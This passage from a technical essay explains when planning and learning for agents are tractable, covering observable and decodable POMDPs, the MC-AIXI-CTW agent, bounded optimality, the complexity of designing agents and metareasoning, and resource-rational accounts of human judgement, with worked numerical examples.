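On its own, this equation shows only that the error falls roughly in proportion to the inverse of time. A planner that acts for $H$ steps needs an error of order $\varepsilon/H^2$, so at that rate the agent would have to remember more steps than the episode has. The proof therefore also uses how much the divergence varies between observations. If the average divergence barely falls, then either the beliefs are farther apart than the basic bound assumes, or some observations reduce the divergence a great deal while others raise it. In both cases the average of its square root shrinks by a constant factor, at least once the divergence is small. A refined argument with a different measure of divergence gives exponential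 forgetting whether or not the divergence is small.

The planner built on this result remembers only the last $L$ actions and observations. It acts as if all states had been equally likely before this window, and it runs backward induction with each possible window as a state. With $O$ possible observations, there are about $(OA)^L$ windows. A length $L$ of order $\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4$ is enough for an ε-optimal policy, so the running time is

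$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $C$, apart from polynomial factors. For a fixed γ this is quasipolynomial. To get a sense of the scale, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$ for $n$ = 1,000, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$.

The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. The proof guarantees only that forgetting multiplies the error by at most $1 - \gamma^4/2^{40}$ per step. At γ = 0.5, halving the error could take 12 trillion steps at this rate, even though the newcomer in the example closed a quarter of the gap after one report. The theorem establishes how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem, but an engineer would have to find a suitable window by experiment.

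Observability also excludes some informative sensors. It requires at least as many possible observations as states, and a sensor can fail to meet it even if it distinguishes every pair of states. For example, suppose a building has two floors, each with an east and a west room, and at each step the sensor reveals either the floor or the side, chosen at random with equal probability. Any two rooms produce different patterns of reports. But an agent that believes it is equally likely to be in the upper east or lower west room expects each of the four reports a quarter of the time, and so does an agent that believes it is equally likely to be in the upper west or lower east room, so γ = 0. If the sensor only has to distinguish every pair of states, planning can take exponential time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (that 3SAT takes exponential time).

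### Learning when the states are never visible

An agent that doesn't know the tables of an observable world can learn them, also in quasipolynomial time, if it can restart any number of times. Golowich and colleagues proved this in a sequel later the same year.

Since a window of recent actions and observations is nearly enough to predict the next observation, the environment behaves almost like an MDP whose states are windows. The agent sees the windows, so it can estimate their transition probabilities by counting. But to get good estimates, it has to cover every hidden state it could reach, and it never finds out which ones it has visited.

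To explore the environment, Golowich and colleagues compare policies by the whole distribution of observations each produces at a given step. They select a small set of policies, one per possible observation, so that any other policy's distribution is a weighted combination of theirs, with weights between −2 and 2. Mathematicians call such a set a barycentric spanner. Trying to produce every possible observation would not reliably explore the environment, because a single state might produce all the observations with equal probability, and an agent could see them all without leaving it.

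Because the sensor is observable, the weighted combinations that hold for the observations also hold for the hidden states. An agent that picks one of the selected policies at random therefore reaches every hidden state at least $1/(4O^2)$ times as often as any policy could, without having to identify the states. With ten possible observations, this factor is 1/400.

This guarantee holds in the agent's estimated model, which may be wrong about states the agent has rarely visited, and small errors at early steps could grow exponentially at later ones. The algorithm therefore revisits every step in each round, mixing in its latest policies. Golowich and colleagues show that in each round, either the model is good enough or the algorithm permanently adds a combination of state and time step to those the agent visits often. After slightly more than $S \times H$ rounds, there are no combinations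 left to add. The agent then computes the best policy for each round's model, tests all these policies in fresh episodes and keeps the one that performs best.

The number of episodes is also quasipolynomial, though Golowich and colleagues think it plausible that a polynomial number would be enough. The agent is judged only on its final policy, not on regret, so it may lose any amount of reward while it explores.

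### Guessing the state from each observation

Dobson and colleagues found a condition on the sensor that is weaker than observability and easier to check. They imagine a decoder that looks at a single observation and guesses the state, possibly at random. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ in every state:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid s)\,D(s \mid y) \;\geq\; \rho \quad \text{for every state } s,$$

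where $D(s \mid y)$ is the probability that the decoder guesses $s$ after observation $y$.

The four-room sensor satisfies this with ρ = 1/2, because each report leaves two possible rooms and the decoder picks one at random. In general, if each observation can come from at most $m$ states, then ρ is at least $1/m$. Observability implies decodability, with ρ at least $\gamma^2/9$, but decodability does not imply observability, as the four-room example shows.

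An agent that knew the exact state at some moment could forget everything before it. A decoder with ρ = 1/2 is right about half the time, but the agent can't tell which guesses are right. Dobson and colleagues show that each guess behaves as if a hidden coin had been tossed beforehand, with probability ρ/2 of a "reveal", where the guess is guaranteed to be correct. The coin tosses are independent of everything the agent does, so a long stretch without a reveal is very unlikely.

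Their planner stores a window of the last $L$ actions, observations and guesses, and a list of probabilities for how long ago the latest reveal happened. If it happened three steps ago, for example, the guess from that step was the true state, and the last three actions and observations determine the exact belief now. The agent's overall belief is the average of these beliefs over the possible times, weighted by the list. The planner rounds the list to a grid so that it can take only finitely many values, then runs backward induction over all combinations of a window and a rounded list. They analyse the planner as if the episode ended, with no further reward, once $L$ steps pass without a reveal. This loses at most $H^2(1-\rho/2)^L$ points.

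The running time for an ε-optimal policy is a polynomial in the size of the input multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{C_1\,AOSH}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho},$$

with constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. This is again quasipolynomial for a fixed ρ. The planner based on forgetting can be faster for long episodes, because the horizon appears only in its exponent and as a single factor in front.

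This argument holds even if the agent's past stays relevant. Dobson and colleagues construct a world with two groups of states, in which the robot moves at random within its group but never leaves it. Half of the reports name two states, one from each group, and the robot is in one of them. The other half only hint at the group, and the hints get weaker as the groups get larger. A newcomer with a wrong belief about the group needs a number of reports proportional to the number of states to correct it. A short window would lose most of this evidence, but the list of probabilities preserves it. The world is still decodable with ρ of at least 1/4, however large the groups are, because the decoder can pick one of the two named states.

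Decodability is also more practical, because linear programming finds the best decoder and its ρ in polynomial time, whereas calculating γ exactly is NP-hard.

The condition still excludes agents that see very little. The sum of the decoder's success probabilities over all states can't exceed the number of possible observations. With ρ = 1/2 and 1,000 states, a sensor therefore needs at least 500 different observations. Dobson and colleagues also cover only planning, so the agent has to know the world's tables from the start.

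### The best decoder for the two-state sensor

For the sensor with success rates of 0.8 in state 1 and 0.7 in state 2, a decoder that always repeats the report has a worst-case success rate of 0.7. If it instead answers "2" with probability $t$ after the report "1", its success rates are $0.8(1-t)$ in state 1 and $0.7 + 0.3t$ in state 2. At $t = 1/11$ both rates are 8/11, so the worst case rises to about 0.727.

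No decoder can beat this worst-case accuracy. Suppose the state is 1 with probability 3/11 and 2 with probability 8/11. After the report "1", the two states are equally likely, so either guess adds 2.4/11 to the probability of being right. After the report "2", the better guess is state 2, which adds 5.6/11. So every decoder is right at most 8/11 of the time on average, and its worst case can't be higher than its average.

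The planner needs a window of

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{2}{\rho}\,\ln\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

steps, or the whole episode if that is shorter. With ρ = 8/11, an episode of 100 steps and an error of at most 1 point, this is 30 steps. For a million steps it is 80. If the planner instead relied on the general rule that γ = 0.5 guarantees ρ of at least $\gamma^2/9$ = 1/36, the formula would give 763 steps. For an episode of 100 steps, the agent would then have to remember everything, so it pays to calculate ρ directly.

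Even 30 steps are too many to plan over, because two actions, two observations and two possible guesses per step give $8^{30}$ windows, or about $10^{27}$. This world allows a much easier method. A belief about two states is a single number, so a planner can round it to the nearest multiple of 1/100,000 and finish within about a second. Decodability becomes useful when there are so many states that a grid over all beliefs would be exponentially large, but the running time is then enormous too. The result is best read as evidence about where the boundary of tractability lies.

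If all the sizes in the problem are at most $K$, an agent following either kind of policy needs to remember only on the order of $(\log K)^2$ bits.

### Why polynomial time is probably out of reach

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* also proves that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can improve much on this kind of running time. The proof adapts the repeated game with the hidden clause, but here the observations usually reveal the clause in time. In a small share of the rounds, the observations give no useful information, and the agent is as badly off as the blind one.

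For these rounds to matter, there must be roughly $e^{2\sqrt{\gamma n}}$ rounds in total for a formula with $n$ variables. For a fixed γ, the size $K$ of the world is therefore exponential in $\sqrt{n}$. If $K$ is $2^{\sqrt{n}}$, then $K^{\log_2 K}$ is $2^n$, so a planner substantially faster than $K^{\log K}$ would solve 3SAT in less than exponential time.

According to Dobson and colleagues, the bound applies even to planners that only need to come within 0.1 points of the best value. It carries over to decodable worlds because every observable world is decodable. Both classes are therefore about as tractable as the hypothesis allows, though the best dependence on γ is unknown. The lower bound requires the exponent to grow at least in proportion to $1/\gamma$, while the exponent for the planner based on forgetting grows as $1/\gamma^4$.

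### AIXI with context trees

MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent by Veness and colleagues, uses AIXI's formula with a set of hypotheses small enough for a computer to handle. Instead of all programs, it considers context trees, which predict each bit of the next observation and reward from the most recent bits of the history.

To use a context tree, the agent reads its history backwards from the latest bit, taking a branch for each bit until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf corresponds to a context, such as "the last bit was 1 and the one before it was 0". If that context has been followed by a 0 $a$ times and by a 1 $b$ times, the agent predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$.

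There are two trees of depth at most 1, five of depth at most 2, and about $10^{181}$ of depth at most 10. The agent nevertheless computes the exact weighted average of all of them, with an algorithm called context tree weighting. It stores a single large tree and calculates for each node $n$

$$P^n = \tfrac12\,P_{kt}(h_n) + \tfrac12\,P^{n0}\,P^{n1},$$

where $h_n$ contains the bits that followed the node's context, $P_{kt}(h_n)$ is the probability that a leaf at this node would have given them, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the two nodes below. One half of the weight goes to the trees that stop at this node and the other half to the trees that branch further. At the maximum depth $D$, only the $P_{kt}$ term remains. The value at the root is the average over all trees.

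Suppose the depth is 1 and the agent has seen eight alternating bits, so that 1 followed 0 four times and 0 followed 1 four times. A tree that doesn't use the context gives these bits a probability of 0.0011. The tree that uses the previous bit gives them 0.2734 × 0.2734 = 0.0748. Both trees began with a weight of 1/2, so the second now has 98.6% of the total weight.

A new bit changes only the nodes along one path, so an update takes on the order of $D$ operations, even though the average covers an enormous number of trees. The weights also favour small trees, as AIXI's weights favour short programs. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same agent, gives an upper bound on the order of $tD\log(|O||R|)$ for the number of nodes in the stored tree after $t$ steps, where $|O|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of possible observations and rewards. In practice,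 this is far fewer nodes than in a full tree.

Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture predicts well if it contains a good model of the environment. If a model with weight $w$ is exactly right, the total expected squared error of the mixture's predictions is at most $-\ln w$, however long the agent acts. For a weight of $2^{-10}$, this bound is about 6.9. Context trees must also learn the probabilities at their leaves, which adds a term to the bound that grows with the logarithm of time. But the theorem covers only predictions for the actions the agent takes, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will try the actions it needs to learn about.

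### Planning by simulation

Expectimax would still take exponential time with this mixture, so the agent estimates the values by simulating possible futures. In each simulation it picks an action, draws the next observation and reward from the mixture, updates the mixture as if they had happened, and repeats this up to its horizon. Then it undoes the updates and records the total reward. A search tree stores the average result for each action after each simulated history. During simulations, the agent favours actions with high averages and adds a bonus for those it has rarely simulated.

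Because the mixture learns during each simulation, the planner can account for the value of information. If an agent doesn't know which of two levers gives a reward, it will find that trying one leads to better choices later in the simulation.

This is the step without a guarantee of efficiency. The averages converge to the true values under the mixture if the search runs long enough, but that can take impractically long. Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Munos showed in 2007 that UCT, the underlying method, can be very slow to find a good path that begins with several moves that look bad. In their example, the time it needs grows like a tower of exponentials whose height increases with search depth.

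A better search algorithm wouldn't fully solve the problem. If the agent knew the right tree and its probabilities, it could treat the last $D$ bits as a visible state and use backward induction, although there can be up to $2^D$ such states. Under the mixture, the value of an action also depends on everything the agent might learn from it, so the agent has to find a Bayes-optimal policy, which is generally intractable. MC-AIXI-CTW therefore makes AIXI's learning efficient for a narrow class of worlds but still plans heuristically.

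### What the agent could play

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small problems, many of them with hidden states, including mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent senses only its surroundings. It received no rules and learned each game from experience. On the smaller problems, it came close to the best possible average reward. It fell short in Pac-Man, where it learned to find food and avoid ghosts but not to hunt the ghosts when it had the chance.

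One of the games was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise chooses at random. An agent that ignores the past averages 0 points per round. The best policy plays scissors whenever the opponent is choosing at random. Those rounds also average 0 points, but a third of them are losses to rock, and after each loss paper is certain to win the next round. These certain wins make up a quarter of all rounds, so the best average is 0.25 points per round. A context tree can represent this opponent easily, because its behaviour depends only on the previous round.

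Context trees do badly when something important happened long ago. If a door code appears on a screen 200 bits before the agent needs it, a tree of depth 100 can't use it. A deeper tree could, but inefficiently, because to use one distant bit it must also branch on every bit in between and learn separately in each resulting context.

Later work mostly enlarges the class of models. In 2022, Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng replaced recent bits with features written in a formal logic, which can refer to events far in the past or relations between objects. They tested their agent on controlling simulated epidemics in large contact networks. In 2023, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter described an agent that keeps an exact mixture while a person supplies new candidate models. Both agents can represent far more than the original, but someone has to provide suitable features or models.

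In 2023, Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, which changes the planning step instead. It learns to predict its own future actions and chooses the best action given those predictions, so it doesn't search over all its future choices. Catt and colleagues proved that it approaches AIXI's performance under certain conditions. But the ideal version still uses a mixture over all computable environments, so the result gives no running time for a real program.

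### The classes compared

| Class | Worlds it can describe | Cost of planning | Cost of learning | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MDPs that restart or have no traps | Any dynamics over a modest number of visible states | Polynomial in the number of states | Polynomial, with regret of order $H\sqrt{SAN}$ | Worlds made of many objects, hidden states |
| Linear MDPs | Any number of visible states, with dynamics that are linear in $d$ known features | Polynomial in $d$ | Polynomial, with regret of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4N}$ | Large worlds in which actions have precise effects, hidden states |
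| Observable POMDPs | Hidden states with any dynamics, if different beliefs predict different observations | Quasipolynomial for fixed γ | Quasipolynomial, with restarts | Fewer observations than states, sensors that confuse mixtures of states |
| Decodable POMDPs | All observable POMDPs with fixed γ, and others in which each observation narrows down the state | Quasipolynomial for fixed ρ | Not covered by Dobson and colleagues | Fewer than $\rho S$ possible observations |
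| Context-tree worlds (MC-AIXI-CTW) | Observations and rewards that depend on the last $D$ bits of history | No efficient guarantee | Order $D$ operations per bit for prediction | Dependence on events more than $D$ bits ago |

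## Does it help to restrict the agent's program instead of the world?

The tractable classes described so far all restrict the world. One can instead restrict the agent to programs that run on a particular machine, with a certain speed and memory. The goal is then to find the program that does best on that machine. Such a program exists even in worlds where no machine could work out the best action in time.

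### From the best action to the best program

A program that used Shannon's method for perfect chess would lose every game under tournament rules, because it would run out of time before making its first move. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call such programs calculatively rational, meaning that they eventually return the choice that was right when they started computing, though possibly far too late to use it.

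Let $V$ be the expected score over a set of environments $E$, each with a known probability. A perfectly rational agent follows the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} V(\pi, E),$$

where the maximum covers all policies, including those that no machine could carry out in time. A bounded-optimal agent has a machine $M$ and runs the program

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E),$$

where $L_M$ contains only the programs that $M$ can run. The world keeps moving while the machine computes, so slow thinking lowers the score in the same way as bad moves do.

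A machine with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Since this number is finite, at least one of the programs has the highest expected score at tournament chess. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, while a perfectly rational one may not. But bounded optimality is relative to the machine, so if every program that fits on it plays terrible chess, the best of them is still bounded-optimal.

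Bounded optimality also differs from an older idea that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971. Good's agent maximises its expected score after subtracting a penalty for time spent thinking. For each decision, it should carry out whichever calculations lead to the best result in the time available. But choosing the calculations also takes time, often more than the original decision. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that this choice can be made in polynomial time for one kind of MDP, yet calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". The agent would have to divide its time between planning and thinking about how to plan, then think about that division, and so on without end.

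Bounded optimality avoids this regress because the agent doesn't have to justify its own program. For example, a chess program might search for ten seconds on every move. This is the wrong amount of time for some moves, but the program is still bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the machine scores better over all its games.

Limiting the programs can also change which behaviour is rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. If players without program limits know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that an equilibrium with almost full cooperation exists if each player is an automaton whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

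### A machine that runs ready-made procedures

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for a simple kind of machine. The machine has a set of decision procedures, each with a known run time $t_i$ and quality $q_i$, the expected score of the action it recommends. A program is a list of procedures to run one after another. When time is up or the list ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality procedure that has finished. Then a new, unrelated problem arrives.

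Suppose a letter-sorting machine has three procedures for reading an address. The quick one takes 1 second and reads 60% of addresses correctly, the medium one takes 2 seconds and reads 75% correctly, and the slow one takes 3 seconds and reads 90% correctly. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second instead lowers the score by a fixed amount $c$, the best program is the procedure with the highest $q_i - ct_i$, where $q_i$ is the procedure's accuracy and $t_i$ is its running time in seconds. When $c$ is 0.1, this is the slow procedure, with a net score of 0.6. When $c$ is 0.2, it is the quick one, with a net score of 0.4.

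A single procedure may no longer be best when the machine doesn't know the deadline. Let $T_i$ be the time at which the $i$-th procedure on the list finishes, $Q_i$ the best quality so far, and $P(t)$ the probability that the deadline has arrived by time $t$. A list of $m$ procedures has the expected score

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[P(T_{i+1}) - P(T_i)\big]\, Q_i, \quad \text{with } P(T_{m+1}) = 1.$$

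If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, the possible lists score as follows.

| Procedures, in order | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Quick | 0.540 |
| Medium | 0.600 |
| Slow | 0.630 |
| Quick, medium | 0.645 |
| Medium, slow | 0.675 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 0.705 |
| Quick, slow | 0.720 |

Running the quick procedure first provides an answer in case the letter arrives early. Adding the medium one isn't worth delaying the slow one.

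A program doesn't have to try every list. Russell and Subramanian prove that some best list runs its procedures in order of increasing quality. When deadlines are spread evenly over a long enough period, putting a procedure $a$ in front of a list changes the score by

$$q_a P(t_{\text{first}}) - q_{\text{last}} P(t_a).$$

The first term is the gain from having $a$'s answer ready while the next procedure runs, and the second is the loss from finishing everything else later. For example, putting the quick procedure before the slow one adds 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Since the change depends only on the first and last procedures already on the list, the designer can start with the most accurate procedure and work backwards, storing the best list that begins with each one. For 40 procedures this takes on the order of 1,600 operations, although about a trillion lists in order of quality are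 possible. For arbitrary deadline probabilities, the time also grows with the total run time of the procedures, but an approximation to any chosen accuracy takes polynomial time.

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter with 40 neural networks that took 1 to 40 seconds to run. They assumed that accuracy rises quickly, from 59% after one second to 93% after three, and then levels off. Letters arrived at random, and the machine could reject a letter it hadn't had time to read. The best list and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the list scored about 7% higher than the single network with no extra hardware. The list's advantage grew as arrival times became less regular.

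The run times and accuracies need not be known in advance. Suppose a learning algorithm produces procedures whose quality is within 0.01 of the best possible for their run time, and estimates each quality to within 0.01. The resulting program scores within 0.03 of the bounded-optimal one. For some kinds of procedure, this takes a polynomial number of training examples.

This is a complete example of a provably bounded-optimal agent, but the proof compares it only with other lists of procedures. A program that passed partial results from one network to the next might do better, but a machine limited to lists can't run it.

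### Allowing for a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster chip or a little more memory may change which program is best. Complexity theory has the same problem with running times and solves it by ignoring constant factors. Russell and Subramanian do this for agents. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that

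$$V^*(l, kM, n) \geq V^*(l', M, n)$$

for every program $l'$ and every $n > n_0$. Here $V^*$ is the worst score over all environments of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the same machine made $k$ times faster. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to match any rival on hard enough problems.

Asymptotic bounded optimality is easier to prove than bounded optimality because the designer doesn't have to account for every instruction. For example, if the task is to output a correct answer, and later answers score less, an ordinary algorithm is asymptotically bounded-optimal if its worst-case running time is within a constant factor of the best possible.

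The looser standard also allows a program that works for any deadline. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, the best for 2 seconds, the best for 4, and so on, and runs them in that order. Suppose another program answers after 5 seconds. The program designed for 8 seconds does at least as well, and the series through that program takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or less than 4 seconds on a machine four times faster. The same factor of four is enough for every deadline, because the last program's time limit is at most twice the deadline, and all the earlier programs together take less time than the last one. The machine needs a signal that the deadline has arrived, or a target quality at which it can stop.

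Such programs are useful as parts of larger systems. In a system that reads an address and then plans a route, for example, the two parts share the available time. Shlomo Zilberstein and Russell showed that if the parts form a tree with limited branching and the total time is known, a program can divide that time among them, and the computation this takes is proportional to the size of the system. The doubling method then removes the need to know the total time in advance.

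The constant factor matters little on hard problems. If the best method for a formula with $n$ variables takes $2^n$ steps, an agent that is four times slower can still solve formulas with only two fewer variables in the same time. But for the same reason, asymptotic bounded optimality doesn't make such problems manageable. It guarantees only that no other program does much better on the same machine.

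### Finding the program is a search too

The mail sorter was easy to design because its designer only had to arrange 40 procedures. Without such a restriction, the designer has to find the best of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs. The definition moves the optimisation from the agent to its designer, who may face a harder problem than the agent did.

Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne studied a simple version of the designer's problem, in which the designer receives a description of a world and a task and must decide whether some agent is guaranteed to accomplish the task. The task is either to reach one of several goal states (an achievement task) or to avoid certain bad states (a maintenance task). An action may have several possible outcomes, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. If the number of steps is limited and the agent can remember everything, deciding whether such an agent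 exists is PSPACE-complete.

*On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents* (Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, 2003) examines whether the problem becomes easier if the agent must be simple. The paper's "reactive" agent looks only at the current state, so its whole program is a table with one action per state. Deciding whether a suitable table exists is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Questions in this class have the form "is there a short program that succeeds on every possible run?"

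In the proof, the agent passes through a row of states and chooses "true" or "false" for one variable in each. After each choice, the world sets another variable to either value. At the end, the agent reaches the goal if a given formula is true. The agent's table can't take the world's settings into account, so the agent succeeds only if its own settings make the formula true for every possible setting of the world's variables. If the world sets no variables, this is ordinary satisfiability, and the design problem is NP-complete, as it is for an agent with unlimited memory. Letting the agent look back over any fixed number of states doesn't change the result.

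Simplifying the agent therefore makes the designer's problem easier, but still hard. Stewart's *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* proves that the problem for agents with full memory is PSPACE-hard even in worlds with only three states and two actions. It stays hard in such small worlds because the rule for the next state can be any polynomial-time program that reads the entire history. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, Wooldridge and Dunne's original problem can be solved in polynomial time.

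### Deciding what to think about

A designer could leave the agent to decide how to use its thinking time. Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three basic forms of this decision are intractable.

In the first example, a newspaper company has to plan delivery routes in three cities between midnight and 5 a.m. It knows exactly how much it will save for each hour of computing it spends on each city. With five hours, its best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city and save 4. One more hour changes the whole plan because the program for the third city produces nothing useful until late in the run.

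The general problem is NP-complete, since it includes the problem of packing a bag with the most valuable items that fit. It can be solved in polynomial time if each extra hour spent on a city always brings a smaller improvement than the last. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that real algorithms often don't behave this way, because many need a set-up phase before they improve anything. The hardness also depends on allowing run times and savings to be very large numbers, and a company with only five whole hours to distribute can try every option.

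The second problem is deciding which of several possible actions to evaluate before choosing one. It is NP-hard even if evaluating an action takes one step and the only values it can reveal are 1 and −1.

The third problem is choosing which questions to ask about the state of the world. A robot comes to a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It earns 2 points for descending a staircase, 1 for jumping over a hole and 0 for walking away, and a wrong guess destroys it. It has three possible tests: checking whether it is indoors, dropping an object and listening, or trying to walk around the gap. If it has time for only one, it should check whether it is indoors, because no other single test can settle the matter. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and choose the second test based on what it hears. This earns 5/12 of a point on average, compared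 with at most 1/3 if it starts with either of the other tests. The best second test depends on the result of the first, as in expectimax, and the general problem is PSPACE-hard.

Given these results, Conitzer and Sandholm propose looking for approximations, easy special cases, and methods that are usually fast. They don't regard the results as an argument against thinking about how to think.

### Can someone pay for the search in advance?

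The usual reply is that an engineer or evolution only has to search for a good program once, and the agent then uses it for the rest of its life. The mail sorter supports this, since a few thousand operations at the factory improve every later sorting decision.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues make a similar argument about people. They propose that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of simple rules of thumb, each suited to certain situations. Every rule is quick to apply, so the theory satisfies the tractable cognition thesis. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019) explains that the theory is appealing as an account of rationality because people can follow such rules, and it seems they should when the rules give accurate answers with little effort.

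But some process has to produce the toolbox. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) treat this as the computational problem of assembling a toolbox that is fast and good enough, given the situations a creature faces and the parts from which rules can be built. They prove that this problem is intractable, and prove the same for two rival theories, in which the mind either consists entirely of specialised modules or makes the best use of limited resources. In their view, an appeal to evolution only moves the intractability from the mind to the process that produced it. They also find that an agent that simply maximises expected utility would be easy to evolve, but couldn't finish its calculations in time.

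Even if the search for the agent's program only has to be done once, it can't try every program. A search that tested $10^{18}$ programs per second for four billion years would get through about $10^{35}$ of them, enough to cover every program of up to 115 bits, or about 14 characters of text.

But Rich and colleagues' result has the same limitation as the claimed proof about human-like AI. It concerns a process that must succeed for every possible set of situations, whereas evolution only had to deal with those on Earth. Natural selection can make progress where partly working designs help an animal survive, just as a combination lock is easy to open if every correct bit raises the score. An explanation that relies on evolution therefore has to show that the relevant environments reward small improvements, and Rich and colleagues are right that merely mentioning evolution doesn't show this.

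Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that in POMDPs, an agent with polynomial memory and time per step most likely can't carry out an optimal policy, even with unlimited planning in advance. The best program within those limits may therefore fall well short of the best policy. A program fitted to one environment may also become obsolete when that environment changes. Russell and Subramanian expect that an agent with too little memory for a lasting solution would have to keep rewriting itself, and their theorems don't cover such agents.

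### People as users of limited resources

Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, applies the idea of bounded optimality to human psychology. It assumes that people use the mental strategy

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \big(\mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result of } h] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h]\big),$$

where $H$ contains the strategies that a human brain can carry out. The cost stands for time and effort. Psychologists use the formula to predict behaviour, including mistakes that a perfectly rational agent would never make.

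One such mistake is that people often fail to consistently choose the answer they have most reason to believe. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 70% likely and answer B 30% likely. Someone who always chooses A is right 70% of the time, but in many experiments people choose each answer about as often as it is likely to be right. According to Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, choosing this way has no justification if thinking takes no resources, but it can make sense under certain limits on memory.

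Sampling is one example of how the effort of deciding can matter. Suppose a person can't read off the probabilities and can only call possible answers to mind, each as often as it is likely to be true. If A is 70% likely to be true, someone who goes with the first answer that comes to mind chooses A 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time. Taking the majority of three answers raises this accuracy to 61%. The two additional samples add about 3.4 percentage points in total, so they are worthwhile only if the effort of each is equivalent to less than 1.7 points of accuracy, and a busy person may do best to go with the first answer.

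Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just considered, has a similar explanation. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10, and 45 among those who saw 65.

On the resource-rational account, people start from the number on the wheel and adjust it step by step. Each step improves the estimate less than the one before, so it eventually makes sense to stop, even though the estimate is still too close to the starting number. The two medians fit a process in which both groups were heading for about 34 but stopped 64% of the way there. This is weak evidence by itself, because two free parameters can fit almost any pair of medians.

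A better test is to vary the penalties for time and error. If people trade accuracy against time, they should adjust less when the penalty for time is higher and more when the penalty for error is higher. In 2018 Lieder and colleagues varied the two penalties separately and found both effects, whether people had come up with the starting number themselves or received it from the experimenter. A habit of adjusting by the same amount every time wouldn't produce this pattern.

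These findings show that people respond sensibly to costs, but not that they use the best strategy available. Gigerenzer and his colleagues object that finding the best trade-off is harder than the original problem, because each added constraint makes optimisation more demanding. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people use another rule of thumb to choose among strategies. The origin of that rule then needs the same kind of explanation as the origin of the toolbox.

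Davis raises a different problem, which is that researchers usually start from the perfect answer and look for the approximation that uses the fewest resources. A rule that doesn't approximate the perfect answer at all can sometimes do better with the same limited resources. People may also save effort by representing the problem differently, for instance by keeping track of fewer possibilities. So a model that fits people's errors could describe the best version of one method, even though a person with the same brain could do better with another.

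## Can a tractable class be rich enough to describe the real world?

Engineers or evolution can find a good program for an agent only if the agent's world has structure that helps the search. Each known tractable class captures some structure, but none comes close to describing the real world. Vanessa Kosoy is looking for what she calls a frugal universal prior, a way of weighting hypotheses that is rich enough for the real world and still keeps planning and learning feasible. Nobody has found one, and her proven results so far concern the simpler task of predicting sequences.

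### What the prior has to do

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out four requirements:

1. The prior gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
2. It includes models sophisticated enough to apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, a program can find a near-optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If there are no traps, a polynomial-time learner has a good regret bound.

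Planning and learning are easy in small MDPs without traps, but priors over these MDPs usually don't assign higher probability to simpler worlds, and small MDPs can't describe complicated worlds. Thirty objects with ten states each already have $10^{30}$ joint states.

Programs with a time limit have the opposite problem. They can describe a great deal, and short programs get more weight, but planning is intractable because the class includes the blind agent's worlds with a hidden clause. Unless P equals NP, a prior that meets the third requirement must leave such worlds out or give them descriptions far longer than the programs that generate them. Kosoy suspects that time limits work badly because they are unrelated to how a program is built from its parts.

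### Describing a large world by its parts

She therefore wants a compositional language, with a few basic pieces and a few operations for combining them. The computation needed for planning should grow with the length of the description, not with the number of states. Thirty independent objects, each with ten states and two actions, can be described with thirty tables of 200 transition probabilities, or 6,000 numbers in total.

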